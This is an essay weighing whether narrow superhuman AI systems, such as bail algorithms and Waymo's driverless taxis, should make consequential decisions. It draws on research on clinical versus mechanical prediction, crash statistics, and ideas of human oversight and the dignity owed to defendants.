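# Should narrow superhuman AI systems take over consequential decisions?

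## Narrow superhuman systems, decisions and degrees of control

Some AI systems now do a single job better than most of the people who used to do it, and courts, hospitals, companies and governments have to settle how much such a system may decide without a person. The driverless car is the most familiar example. The passenger chooses a restaurant and enters its address, and the software does all the driving, including steering, braking, watching for cyclists and picking a lane. Now suppose the car also picks the restaurant, because it infers from the time and past trips that the passenger wants lunch. The software is then choosing the destination as well as how to get there.

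Nothing about the driving has. Engineers leave the destination out of the job altogether: FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated-vehicle terms, limits the driving task to the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic and excludes "selection of destinations and waypoints". Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, used the same example and expected people to balk, since they usually have a particular shop or restaurant in mind. That is partly a complaint about missing information, and better software could meet it. Other differences would remain. Millions of safe miles are evidence about driving and no evidence at all about lunch. Everybody agrees on what a crash is, while a good lunch depends on who is eating. And the passenger is entitled to pick a bad restaurant. (Whether people lose some freedom even when the car picks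 well is a dispute of its own.)

The argument is about consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect someone's life, health, liberty, income or rights, or the safety of many people. Choosing a restaurant for lunch is not one of them, but it involves the same gap between doing a task well and being the right one to decide. The gap is easier to see in that choice than in a decision about imprisonment.

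### Better than whom?

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) rates AI systems on generality and performance. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance is how well the system does those tasks compared with people.

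| Level | Performance | Narrow examples, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | no comparison | calculator software, compilers |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, toxicity detectors |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
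| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5, Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

The percentiles are based only on adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares the machine with literate, fluent people. The bottom row is very demanding, and AlphaFold is in it because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence better than the world's top scientists can. Stockfish is in the same row for chess, but Deep Blue, which beat the reigning world champion in 1997, is one row higher.

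Few of the systems that people debate delegating decisions to belong in that bottom row, and few need to. When people call a driving system or a risk score "superhuman", they often mean that it beats the average person at the task, which is a much weaker claim than that it beats everyone. Regulators don't require systems to beat everyone either. The first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require a driving system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A car could meet that standard and still drive worse than many careful people.

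A narrow superhuman system is an AI system that outperforms people at one task or family of tasks and is not competent outside it. The word "superhuman" is vague unless we specify whether the system outperforms the average person, the expert, or everyone. The human performance against which a system is compared is its human benchmark, and choosing it takes judgement. Morris and colleagues point out that a driver without modern safety aids is a poor benchmark for a self-driving car, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. They also warn that a system can perform at a lower level in actual use than in the laboratory. They rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work.

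Average error rates also don't show which cases a system gets wrong. Suppose a program misreads 4 scans in 100 and a radiologist misreads 6 (the numbers are invented). The program's 4 errors could all be scans that any radiologist would have read correctly. So a program that outperforms radiologists across many scans may still do worse than they would on a particular patient's scan.

A system's performance also doesn't determine how much people let it do. Morris and colleagues measure autonomy on a separate six-level scale. At level 0 people work without AI. At level 1 a person fully controls the task and uses AI as a tool for the dull parts. At level 2 the AI is a consultant, with a substantive role but only when a person calls on it. At level 3 the person and the AI collaborate as equals. At level 4, which the paper labels "AI as an Expert", the AI leads and the person guides it or does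 sub-tasks. At level 5 the AI is fully autonomous. In this scheme, higher performance makes higher autonomy possible but doesn't require it. For example, no human can beat the best chess programs, but players use them as training partners, which the paper classifies as level 3.

The scheme fits cars less well. According to the paper, a car that can drive itself everywhere would probably be a Virtuoso or Superhuman narrow system, yet in its table only general systems unlock full autonomy. Driverless taxis already carry passengers, and they are very narrow systems. Full autonomy within one small task seems to be a real category, and most of the hard cases about delegation fall into it.

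### The four parts of a decision

"Letting the machine decide" covers several things, because a decision has at least four parts: predicting the outcomes of each option, weighing them against one another, choosing, and having the authority to act on the choice.

In a bail decision, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Even if an algorithm could estimate the probability *p* that the defendant will commit an offence if released better than any living judge, it would supply only that prediction. Somebody would still have to judge how bad the offence would be (*H*) and how bad it is to jail a person who has not been convicted (*C*, which includes the lost job and the effect on children at home as well as the confinement itself). The expected harm of release is *p* × *H* and the harm of detention is *C*, so jail is the lesser evil only when *p* is greater than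 *C*/*H*.

If a court regards the offence as ten times as bad as the detention, the threshold is 10%; if only twice as bad, it is 50%. A defendant with a 20% risk goes to jail under the first view and home under the second, even though the prediction is the same. More data on past defendants would make the 20% estimate more precise but would not settle what *C*/*H* ought to be. The calculation is crude, since it assumes that jail prevents the offence entirely and causes no later harm, but a more careful version would need more such weights.

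Choosing is a further step, because the judge has more than two options, including ankle tags, curfews, regular check-ins and text messages before the hearing. Someone has to think of these options before anything can rank them. Authority is different again, because only the judge's order obliges the jailer to act, even if a statistician has a better estimate.

People can hand the later parts of a decision to software as well. A legislature might set the threshold by statute and require that every defendant below it be released automatically. Legislators would then have done the weighing, the software would make the choice, and the statute would give that choice authority. Software can also take over the choice without a vote. If the official who receives a score always follows it, the score determines the outcome, even if the official is formally responsible. The EU's Court of Justice recognised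 this in the SCHUFA case, named after a German credit agency, when it held that producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision (cited in Baum and Laux, 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*).

The split between prediction and weighing isn't clean, because deciding what to predict (any new arrest, or only a violent one) already involves some weighing. Still, it helps explain why superhuman chess troubles so few people. The rules of chess put checkmate above everything else, so choosing a move depends almost entirely on Stockfish's forecast of who will win. AlphaFold only makes a prediction, and a chemist decides what to do about the protein. Driving to a given address is closer to chess than it looks, because nearly everyone wants to arrive, obey the law and hit nobody. Setting bail and choosing lunch are much less like chess, because people want different things from those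 decisions.

### Degrees of control

Delegation means letting a system's output take effect without a person approving the individual case. Its opposite is case-level control, where a person approves, or can change, each decision before it takes effect. Under system-level control, people set the aim, limits and tests, watch the results and can stop the system, but do not approve each case. An organisation can combine delegation with system-level control, and a sensible one will want to. It can also delegate with neither kind of control, by switching a system on and never checking it again.

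Policy documents mostly describe human control in terms of loops. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common version, in which a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. It ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest, and notes that over-the-loop review catches harm to an individual late.

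The terms for human oversight are not used consistently. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's data protection regulator, uses both "over the loop" and "on the loop" to mean that a supervisor can take over or adjust the system while it runs, as a driver can change the route on a satnav. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that an EU expert group defined "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, which is much weaker than requiring human approval. According to the summary, the group thought this capability was often impossible or undesirable.

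Baum and Laux's cleaner test asks what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate, and in the loop, if no decision is made, but a switch, and on the loop, if the decision goes ahead anyway. An older scale of automation puts these roles at adjacent levels. At the lower level, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at the higher one it allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Yet if an official has gone home for the day, every decision is blocked at the lower level and goes ahead at the higher one.

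A single car can contain several of these arrangements. In Baum and Laux's example, the car changes lanes only with the person's approval, so the person is a gate. It picks its own route unless the person overrides it, so for that decision the person is a switch. It brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react, so a person can only adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. They call this last kind of control anticipatory, and also describe a slower kind in which someone reads the logs each day or week and corrects the system for next time. In both kinds, people can change the process that produces decisions but can't alter the decision at hand.

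The "loop" terms translate fairly well into case-level and system-level control. A human in the loop has case-level control. So does a human on the loop, provided they have a real chance to step in before the decision takes effect. If they only see the decision afterwards, their control is system-level, however the product is marketed. A human over the loop, in the sense of setting objectives and reviewing totals, also has system-level control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction with hospital examples. A radiologist who corrects the AI's report on one patient exercises real-time oversight, and a designer who watches for the model's accuracy drifting over many patients, and eventually retrains it, exercises systemic oversight.

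People sometimes can't review each decision an AI system makes. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) records that Grab, a ride-hailing company, matches drivers to riders more than 5,000 times a minute, and therefore leaves people out of the loop while continuing to review how the model performs. "Out of the loop" understates the human role here, because Grab delegates the individual matches but keeps control of the system. Under the PDPC's framework, organisations should consider how probable and how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be, and a bad match seldom hurts anyone. But decisions made too quickly for human review can also be dangerous. The framework describes a human in the loop as impractical for driverless vehicles, where a wrong decision can kill.

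One can fairly object to calling the system-level arrangement "control". Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve that word for operational measures that act before or during a system's use, and call policy-level supervision and after-the-fact review "oversight". They argue that oversight meant to prevent harm needs some control behind it, because spotting a failure does nothing unless someone can then act. In their terms, system-level control includes both, since the limits set in advance are control and the monthly review of results is oversight. A committee that reads the reports but cannot stop the system therefore doesn't have system-level control of it.

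### Delegating on purpose

In 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles for AI, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, has promoted since. Under the principle on human control, people "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and the purpose of delegating is "to accomplish human-chosen objectives".

Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist whom Conn interviewed about the principle, found it hard to see what would count as breaking it, since people build AI systems and so have, in some sense, delegated whatever the systems do. He thought the principle adds a requirement that people have decided which decisions the machines make. His example is a walking robot, whose operator doesn't want to approve each footstep and is content to leave the feet to the machine so long as they don't conflict with a higher-level command. On this reading,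 people can delegate many decisions as long as they do so deliberately. A society that handed over thousands of decisions could comply if it had thought about each kind first, but an office that had drifted into following a score nobody chose to obey would not.

Greene expected trouble with more flexible systems. An employer who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that murder is forbidden, and a machine may not follow such unstated assumptions. A system that only steers can do fewer unexpected things, so narrowness reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it.

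As the restaurant example shows, the principle requires that humans choose but doesn't specify which humans. If the taxi company sets its cars to pick the lunch stop, a human has chosen both to delegate and the objective, but that human isn't the passenger. The principle also gives no guidance on how much people should delegate when they do so deliberately, and Conn's interviewees already disagreed about this. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, wanted to keep people in the loop until it could be shown that leaving them out was beneficial more often than not. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought the answer depended on the decision.

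That disagreement has produced three positions. The first is to delegate to the better decision-maker, because keeping people in charge when a system makes fewer or less harmful errors causes avoidable losses of life, liberty or money. The second is to reserve certain decisions for people however accurate the machine becomes, because those affected are owed more than accuracy. The third is to control the system instead of each decision, so that people answer for its aims, limits, tests and results and can stop it, but don't have to approve individual cases.

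## The case for letting the better decision-maker decide

The argument for delegation has three premises. First, human error in consequential decisions does great harm. Second, for some of these decisions, an AI system makes fewer or less harmful errors than the people who decide now. Third, anyone who knows a better decision-maker is available but keeps the worse one is responsible for the harm the better one would have prevented. If all three are true of a decision, the system should make it.

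Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. People already accept the third about equipment, though it sounds harsh. Suppose a hospital can buy either of two scanners at the same price, and one misleads doctors in 6 cases out of 100 and the other in 4. If the hospital knowingly chose the worse one, it would owe an explanation to the two extra patients in every 100 whose doctors were misled. Defenders of delegation think nothing important changes when the worse instrument is a person. Their opponents disagree, and no measurement will settle the dispute. The second premise is about error rates, which psychologists began measuring long before anyone talked about superhuman AI.

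The conclusion also needs slightly more than the premises supply. A system that beats an unaided person might still do worse than a person who uses the system, so full delegation has to win that comparison too. (Whether human reviewers improve a machine's decisions is a question with its own evidence.)

### Experts against formulas

Researchers started by comparing two ways of combining the same facts about a person. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls them clinical and mechanical. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, turns the facts into a prediction.

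In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula, for outcomes such as academic results, recovery after electroshock therapy and parole violations. The formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly every study. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer*, Meehl counted only one study in the experts' favor, and even that was generous.

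Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even a crude formula can predict better than human judges. Professors at the University of Oregon rated 111 psychology graduate students some years after admission. A formula using each student's entrance-test score, earlier grades and college, with weights fitted to the data, correlated 0.38 with those ratings, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. The admissions committee's judgements correlated 0.19, although Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 of the students. When he dropped the fitted weights, put the three measures on a common scale and added them up, the correlation rose to 0.48.

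Dawes tabulated five such studies. In four of them, even formulas with random weights beat the average human judge, provided that each factor counted in the right direction, and in the fifth they tied. He attributed this to people being good at knowing what to look for but bad at adding it up. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had coded did predict survival.

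A later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The mechanical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the experts were ahead in no more than 5% of 136 studies. So the two were nearly tied in around half of the studies. A tie may still be a reason to use mechanical methods, which are cheaper to run, but it isn't evidence that the experts made avoidable errors.

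These formulas are superhuman only in a weak sense, because they beat the average expert at predictions that nobody makes well. Even the 0.48 correlation at Oregon accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Dawes also limited his claim to comparisons in which the expert and the formula had the same codable information. An expert may know something the formula doesn't include. In Meehl's example, a model gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he is in hospital with a broken leg.

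Not every algorithm beats every human. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid paid 400 people online to each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, was right 65% of the time. In the score's defence, the participants received a short list of relevant facts, and Dawes thought choosing those facts was the most important part of the job. But a three-point lead over people recruited online is a weak reason for handing over decisions about anyone's liberty. The second premise has to be shown for each tool.

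### The bail study

The best-known attempt to show that an algorithm can make better decisions than judges is a study of bail. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody can find out what he would have done if released, so an algorithm can learn only from the defendants whom judges released. If a judge jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the file, such as threatening a witness in the corridor, the algorithm may mistake him for one of the harmless defendants he resembles on paper.

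*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) avoids much of this problem because cases are assigned to judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges face similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. The court knows how the lenient judge's 90 behaved. The algorithm ranks those 90 by risk and jails the 10 riskiest, leaving 80 free, as the strict judge did. If the algorithm's 80 commit fewer offences than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen the extra ten to jail better than the strict judge did. The comparison doesn't require knowing how any jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

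However, this test covers only the algorithm's choices about whom to jail among people a lenient judge released. Evaluating a policy that also frees people whom judges jailed requires estimating what those people would have done if released, so the results depend more on assumptions.

In one of the study's simulations, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate. Alternatively, it could cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues knew that judges might care about more than the quantity the algorithm predicted, so they checked other outcomes. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. (Whether a better prediction generally makes for a better decision is a harder question.)

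The second figure is more disturbing for a defender of human judges. If it is even half right, courts are jailing many people for no gain in safety. Both figures are upper estimates from simulations, but they are much closer than the example of Dawes's students to the kind of harm the argument is about.

### Noise

Kleinberg and colleagues could run their test only because judges differ so much. Mullainathan, one of the economists behind the study, writes elsewhere that judges vary widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and that a single judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein called this kind of variation noise in their 2021 book *Noise*. Noise differs from bias, which is error in a consistent direction.

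A standard result in statistics is that the average squared error of a set of judgements equals their bias squared plus their variance. Suppose a type of defendant has a true risk of offending of 20%, and three judges estimate it at 10%, 20% and 30%. The judges are right on average, so their bias is zero, but their average squared error is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, or about 67. A formula that puts every such defendant at 25% is always wrong by five percentage points, but its squared error is only 25. A slightly biased rule can therefore be more accurate than judges who are right on average, because each defendant is assessed by a single judge.

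This may explain why, according to Dawes, a statistical formula built to imitate a particular expert usually predicts better than the expert. In one study, that was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists. Most of the gain seems to come from the formula's consistency rather than from the expert's judgment about how to weigh the evidence, because formulas with random weights did about as well as the imitations.

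Some of the variation between judges comes from different thresholds for jail, even when they agree about the risk, rather than from error. Software would end that disagreement too, but only because somebody had chosen one threshold for everybody. Choosing it is a value judgment, though a single threshold may well be fairer than letting the outcome depend on which judge hears the case.

### Driverless cars

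Driving now offers better evidence for the second premise than bail does, because driverless cars are already on the road and people can count their crashes. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities up to June 2026, with 0.01 fatal or serious-injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. These were still the company's latest figures in October, when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution covered them in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026).

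The rates correspond to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate. A count this small could be low partly by luck. If chance were the only source of error, three observed crashes would be consistent with a true average of up to about nine, which is still roughly 85% below the benchmark. Three crashes are too few to draw any conclusion about deaths alone.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported a smaller overall advantage in its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026).

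| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Cities | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | the same without Atlanta |
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | no figure |
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes a person would typically report to police | not a headline figure | 68% fewer |

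The 95% and 68% figures differ mostly because they cover different kinds of crashes. The two estimates nearly match for crashes with any injury. The cars' advantage seems to be largest in the worst crashes, and the broad category includes many that caused only dents.

Any comparison with human drivers depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 797 crashes in six months under a federal order that defines a crash as any physical contact. By Waymo's own estimate, 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed nobody's speed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers don't report scrapes like that, and IIHS notes that about half of all human crashes, and a third of those with injuries, never reach the police. A comparison has to correct for this difference in reporting,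 and the two analyses did so in opposite ways.

IIHS researchers reviewed 736 public-road crashes involving several companies' automated cars and kept the 22% they judged a reasonable person would have reported. They counted crashes in which an airbag went off, for example, but not those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Of the crashes they kept, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) uses those 64 to report a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people.

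Waymo assumed that 32% of human crashes with any injury go unreported, and raised the human benchmark to 3.77 per million miles to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and the 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%. The correction is reasonable, and IIHS's estimate of unreported injuries supports it. Waymo made no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything understates the cars' advantage.

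Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers also depends on where its cars drive. Its benchmark covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where the cars drive most. The serious-injury benchmark is 0.39 in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so the same crash rate would be about four times as high relative to the benchmark in Phoenix. IIHS also found large differences between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo's later figures show big reductions in injury crashes in San Francisco and Austin, but the years, outcomes and benchmarks all differ, so it's hard to tell how much the cars improved.

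The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The average driver is sometimes drunk or half asleep, and may be driving a fifteen-year-old car. According to Infobae, critics say that comparing such drivers with new cars full of sensors mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Morris and colleagues made a similar point about drivers without safety aids. The complaint is fair, though the benchmark rate of injury crashes is between five and six times Waymo's, so a careful person in a modern car would have to be that much safer than the average driver to match Waymo. Some people surely are, and a sober driver with good brakes who takes a Waymo because of the 82% figure may gain very little.

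For a city, though, the relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise have driven those miles, including tired and drunk drivers. If Waymo's passengers would mostly have taken ordinary taxis, the right benchmark is taxi drivers, which neither analysis uses.

The gains also vary with the kind of crash. In Waymo's data, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. The drop was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. These figures include crashes regardless of fault, and a car has limited ability to keep the driver behind from hitting it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

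Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that dashboards like Waymo's can serve as public relations and play down edge cases and embarrassing traffic jams, according to Infobae. Crash rates do leave a lot out, such as the cars that stalled in a San Francisco blackout. They also cover only one company. Firms must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for its competitors. Still, an outside body using cleaned-up federal crash reports got nearly the same answer as Waymo on the harm most people care about in driving. For surface streets in these cities, the second premise looks true of Waymo's cars compared with the average driver.

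### Algorithm aversion and the cost of waiting

People often reject a better system even after seeing that it is better, a tendency usually called algorithm aversion. In an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, described in Behavioral Scientist, participants predicted how well business students would do. They first saw an algorithm's practice answers, which were generally far better than their own. Although they would be paid for accuracy, most still relied on their own judgement and earned less. The researchers thought the algorithm's apparently stupid mistakes had put participants off, while the participants' own mistakes felt ordinary to them.

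Dawes had seen the same resistance to formulas decades earlier. A hospital in Ann Arbor tried a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis but dropped it because it made obvious errors, even though Dawes knew of no clinician who had ever beaten it. A university dean dismissed a formula whose predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with later success, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee's, saying that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes thought the dean was assuming that a better method must exist, and that people assume this because they want the future to be predictable.

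Another experiment by Dietvorst points to a more specific mistake. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* reports that people who had to decide whether to switch to an algorithm compared it with the score they needed for a bonus. They didn't compare it with their own, worse, performance. When the researchers made the algorithm the default and asked what it would take to switch away from it, more people used it and they did better. (The study was preliminary.)

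Regulators and voters can make the same mistake with cars. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 21 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles, and its cars have about 1. Suppose a regulator insists on waiting for a car that never seriously injures anyone. For every 100 million miles people drive during the wait, they have about 20 serious-injury crashes that the imperfect car would have avoided. Once the perfect car arrives, it prevents about one more crash over the same distance than the imperfect car would have. If mileage stays constant, it would take around 20 years of flawless driving to make up for each year of waiting.

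The calculation assumes that the rates would hold in new cities and larger fleets, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that nothing would be learned by waiting. A short delay that produces good evidence about snow or freeways can be worthwhile, and so can a gradual rollout, which gathers the evidence while the cars are already preventing crashes. The calculation is an argument only against waiting for a machine that makes no mistakes when the alternative is a person who does.

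Dawes put the moral point more bluntly. He overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview, and ask how they could tell what she was like. He answered that they couldn't, and that they couldn't have learned it from an interview either. Her grades at least recorded three and a half years of work. If adding up a few numbers selects or diagnoses people more accurately, he wrote, then to do anything else "is cheating the people we serve". This is the third premise, which Dawes applied nearly fifty years ago to a sum that anyone could do on paper.

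### Is distrust a reason to wait?

The experiments on aversion weaken the case for holding a system back just because people distrust it. Their distrust might reflect something that the error rates miss, but participants rejected algorithms that they had just seen perform better, to their own disadvantage. The public, however, has less information than those participants had. A resident of Austin gets most of the available figures from the company that runs the cars, and for other companies there are no crash rates at all. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer on a limited scale, but says that the present data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Distrust based on this lack of data is sensible, and it's a reason to make companies publish their mileage and to move more slowly with the ones that won't.

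Distrust also matters whether or not it is justified, because a safer system saves nobody if people refuse to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people slightly adjust an algorithm's forecast of a student's percentile rank. Behavioral Scientist reports that this made them more willing to use the algorithm, even when they could change the forecast by only two points. The adjusted forecasts were slightly less accurate than the algorithm's own, but still better than those people made without it. Some resistance has nothing to do with accuracy. Officials in several large American cities object to Waymo over disrupted traffic and lost driving jobs, according to Infobae. A lower crash rate doesn't resolve either complaint, and a city has to weigh both against the injuries avoided.

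A third version of the objection is that pedestrians never consented to share the street with driverless cars. They never consented to share it with drunk drivers either, and Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. A passenger who distrusts the cars can take another taxi and bear the risk of that choice personally. If people who distrust the cars can keep them off the road, they put that risk on others, some of whom would have preferred the safer car.

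This reply works less well for bail. A defendant can't choose another court, and a better algorithm mostly benefits other people, namely those who would otherwise have been victims of crime and the low-risk defendants who are released. The court can tell a man kept in jail that the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a judge would, but he can accept that and still object that no person considered his case.

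## The case for reserving some decisions to people

The man in jail who objects that no person considered his case thinks the court owed him more than a correct answer. People who want to reserve decisions for humans share this view but disagree about how many decisions it applies to.

The broad form of the view holds that a person must decide every consequential case. Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* puts the idea in its title and finds similar unease in European and American policy documents. Taken literally, the broad form would ban driverless taxis, since braking affects the safety of everyone nearby and nobody can approve each touch of the brakes. Requiring a human decision can do harm even when there is plenty of time. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where a machine-learning tool was very good at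 finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment and found defective pipes at a far lower rate, with no obvious benefit to anyone's dignity.

The limited form of the case reserves some decisions for people, such as killing, nuclear launch, criminal punishment and the choice of public aims, for different reasons. The choice of public aims has no correct answer for a machine to find. For example, a better traffic forecast can't settle whether a city should prefer shorter commutes or quieter streets. Nuclear launch systems have no track record, and they can't be tested in real use as Waymo's cars were, over the many millions of miles needed to show that they crash less often than people do. The claim that people are owed more than accuracy matters most for punishment and killing.

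### A defendant the algorithm would release

That claim is hardest to defend when the human is less accurate than the AI. Suppose a bail algorithm estimates a defendant's risk of offending at 5%, and the legislature has set the threshold for jail at 10%. The judge hears him, finds him evasive and jails him anyway. Suppose also that when this court's judges disagree with the algorithm, the algorithm is usually right.

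One argument is that a court owes the defendant judgment by someone who can grasp what the decision means to him. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka thinks that existing duties, such as a judge's to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient, require somebody to make a life-changing decision their own, knowing what it will do to this particular person. An AI system can't do that, in her view, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and isn't vulnerable in the way people are. A judge who only reads out the system's answer doesn't do it either. On her account, the duty is therefore unmet even when the system reaches the same conclusion as human experts.

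Susienka's argument is persuasive when the judge and the algorithm agree, since the defendant then gets a human decision that is just as accurate. It is harder to accept when the algorithm would correctly release him but the judge, who understands what months in jail would mean, detains him by mistake. Susienka identifies a real loss in handing the decision to an algorithm, but she doesn't say how much wrongful detention would be worth accepting to avoid it.

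She also objects that an algorithm judges people by statistics about others, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. That claim is too strong, because if 5% of defendants with a record like his later offend, that is a reason to release him. The judge, too, presumably learned to suspect evasive defendants from other people's cases.

She could avoid this problem, though. If the human decision is owed to the defendant, he can presumably waive it, and a court could let an algorithm release people but allow only a person to jail them. This rule fits her main examples, a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, because both are decisions against someone. It also fits Human Rights Watch's *Can Algorithms Save Us from Human Error?* (2019), which accepts that an algorithm may sentence more rationally than a hungry or prejudiced judge but argues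 that absolving the judge of responsibility for taking away someone's liberty offends dignity.

Under the asymmetric rule, the defendant in the hard case is released. The rule does harm in the opposite case, when the judge frees a man whom the algorithm correctly rates as dangerous and he goes on to hurt someone. Many legal systems already treat wrongly jailing people as worse than wrongly freeing them, so they may accept this. But the rule gives defendants' losses more weight than victims' losses, and the victims could fairly say that the court had a duty to them too.

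Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judges on grounds of democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be open to having such decisions made about them, a condition they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants themselves. Because a machine can't be a defendant today, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges only once that changes.

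Role-reversibility explains why a jury has a standing that an expert panel lacks. It helps the defendant less in the hard case, because the judge who wrongly jails him also satisfies it, although a bail judge may be unlikely ever to become a defendant. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. Some reversibility would also survive if software applied the 10% threshold, because the legislators who set the threshold are subject to it too.

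In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Mercy only helps the defendant, so this argument supports the asymmetric rule and does not support a judge who wants to jail someone the algorithm would free. But mercy that depends on the judge looks a lot like noise to a defendant with the same record and a sterner judge.

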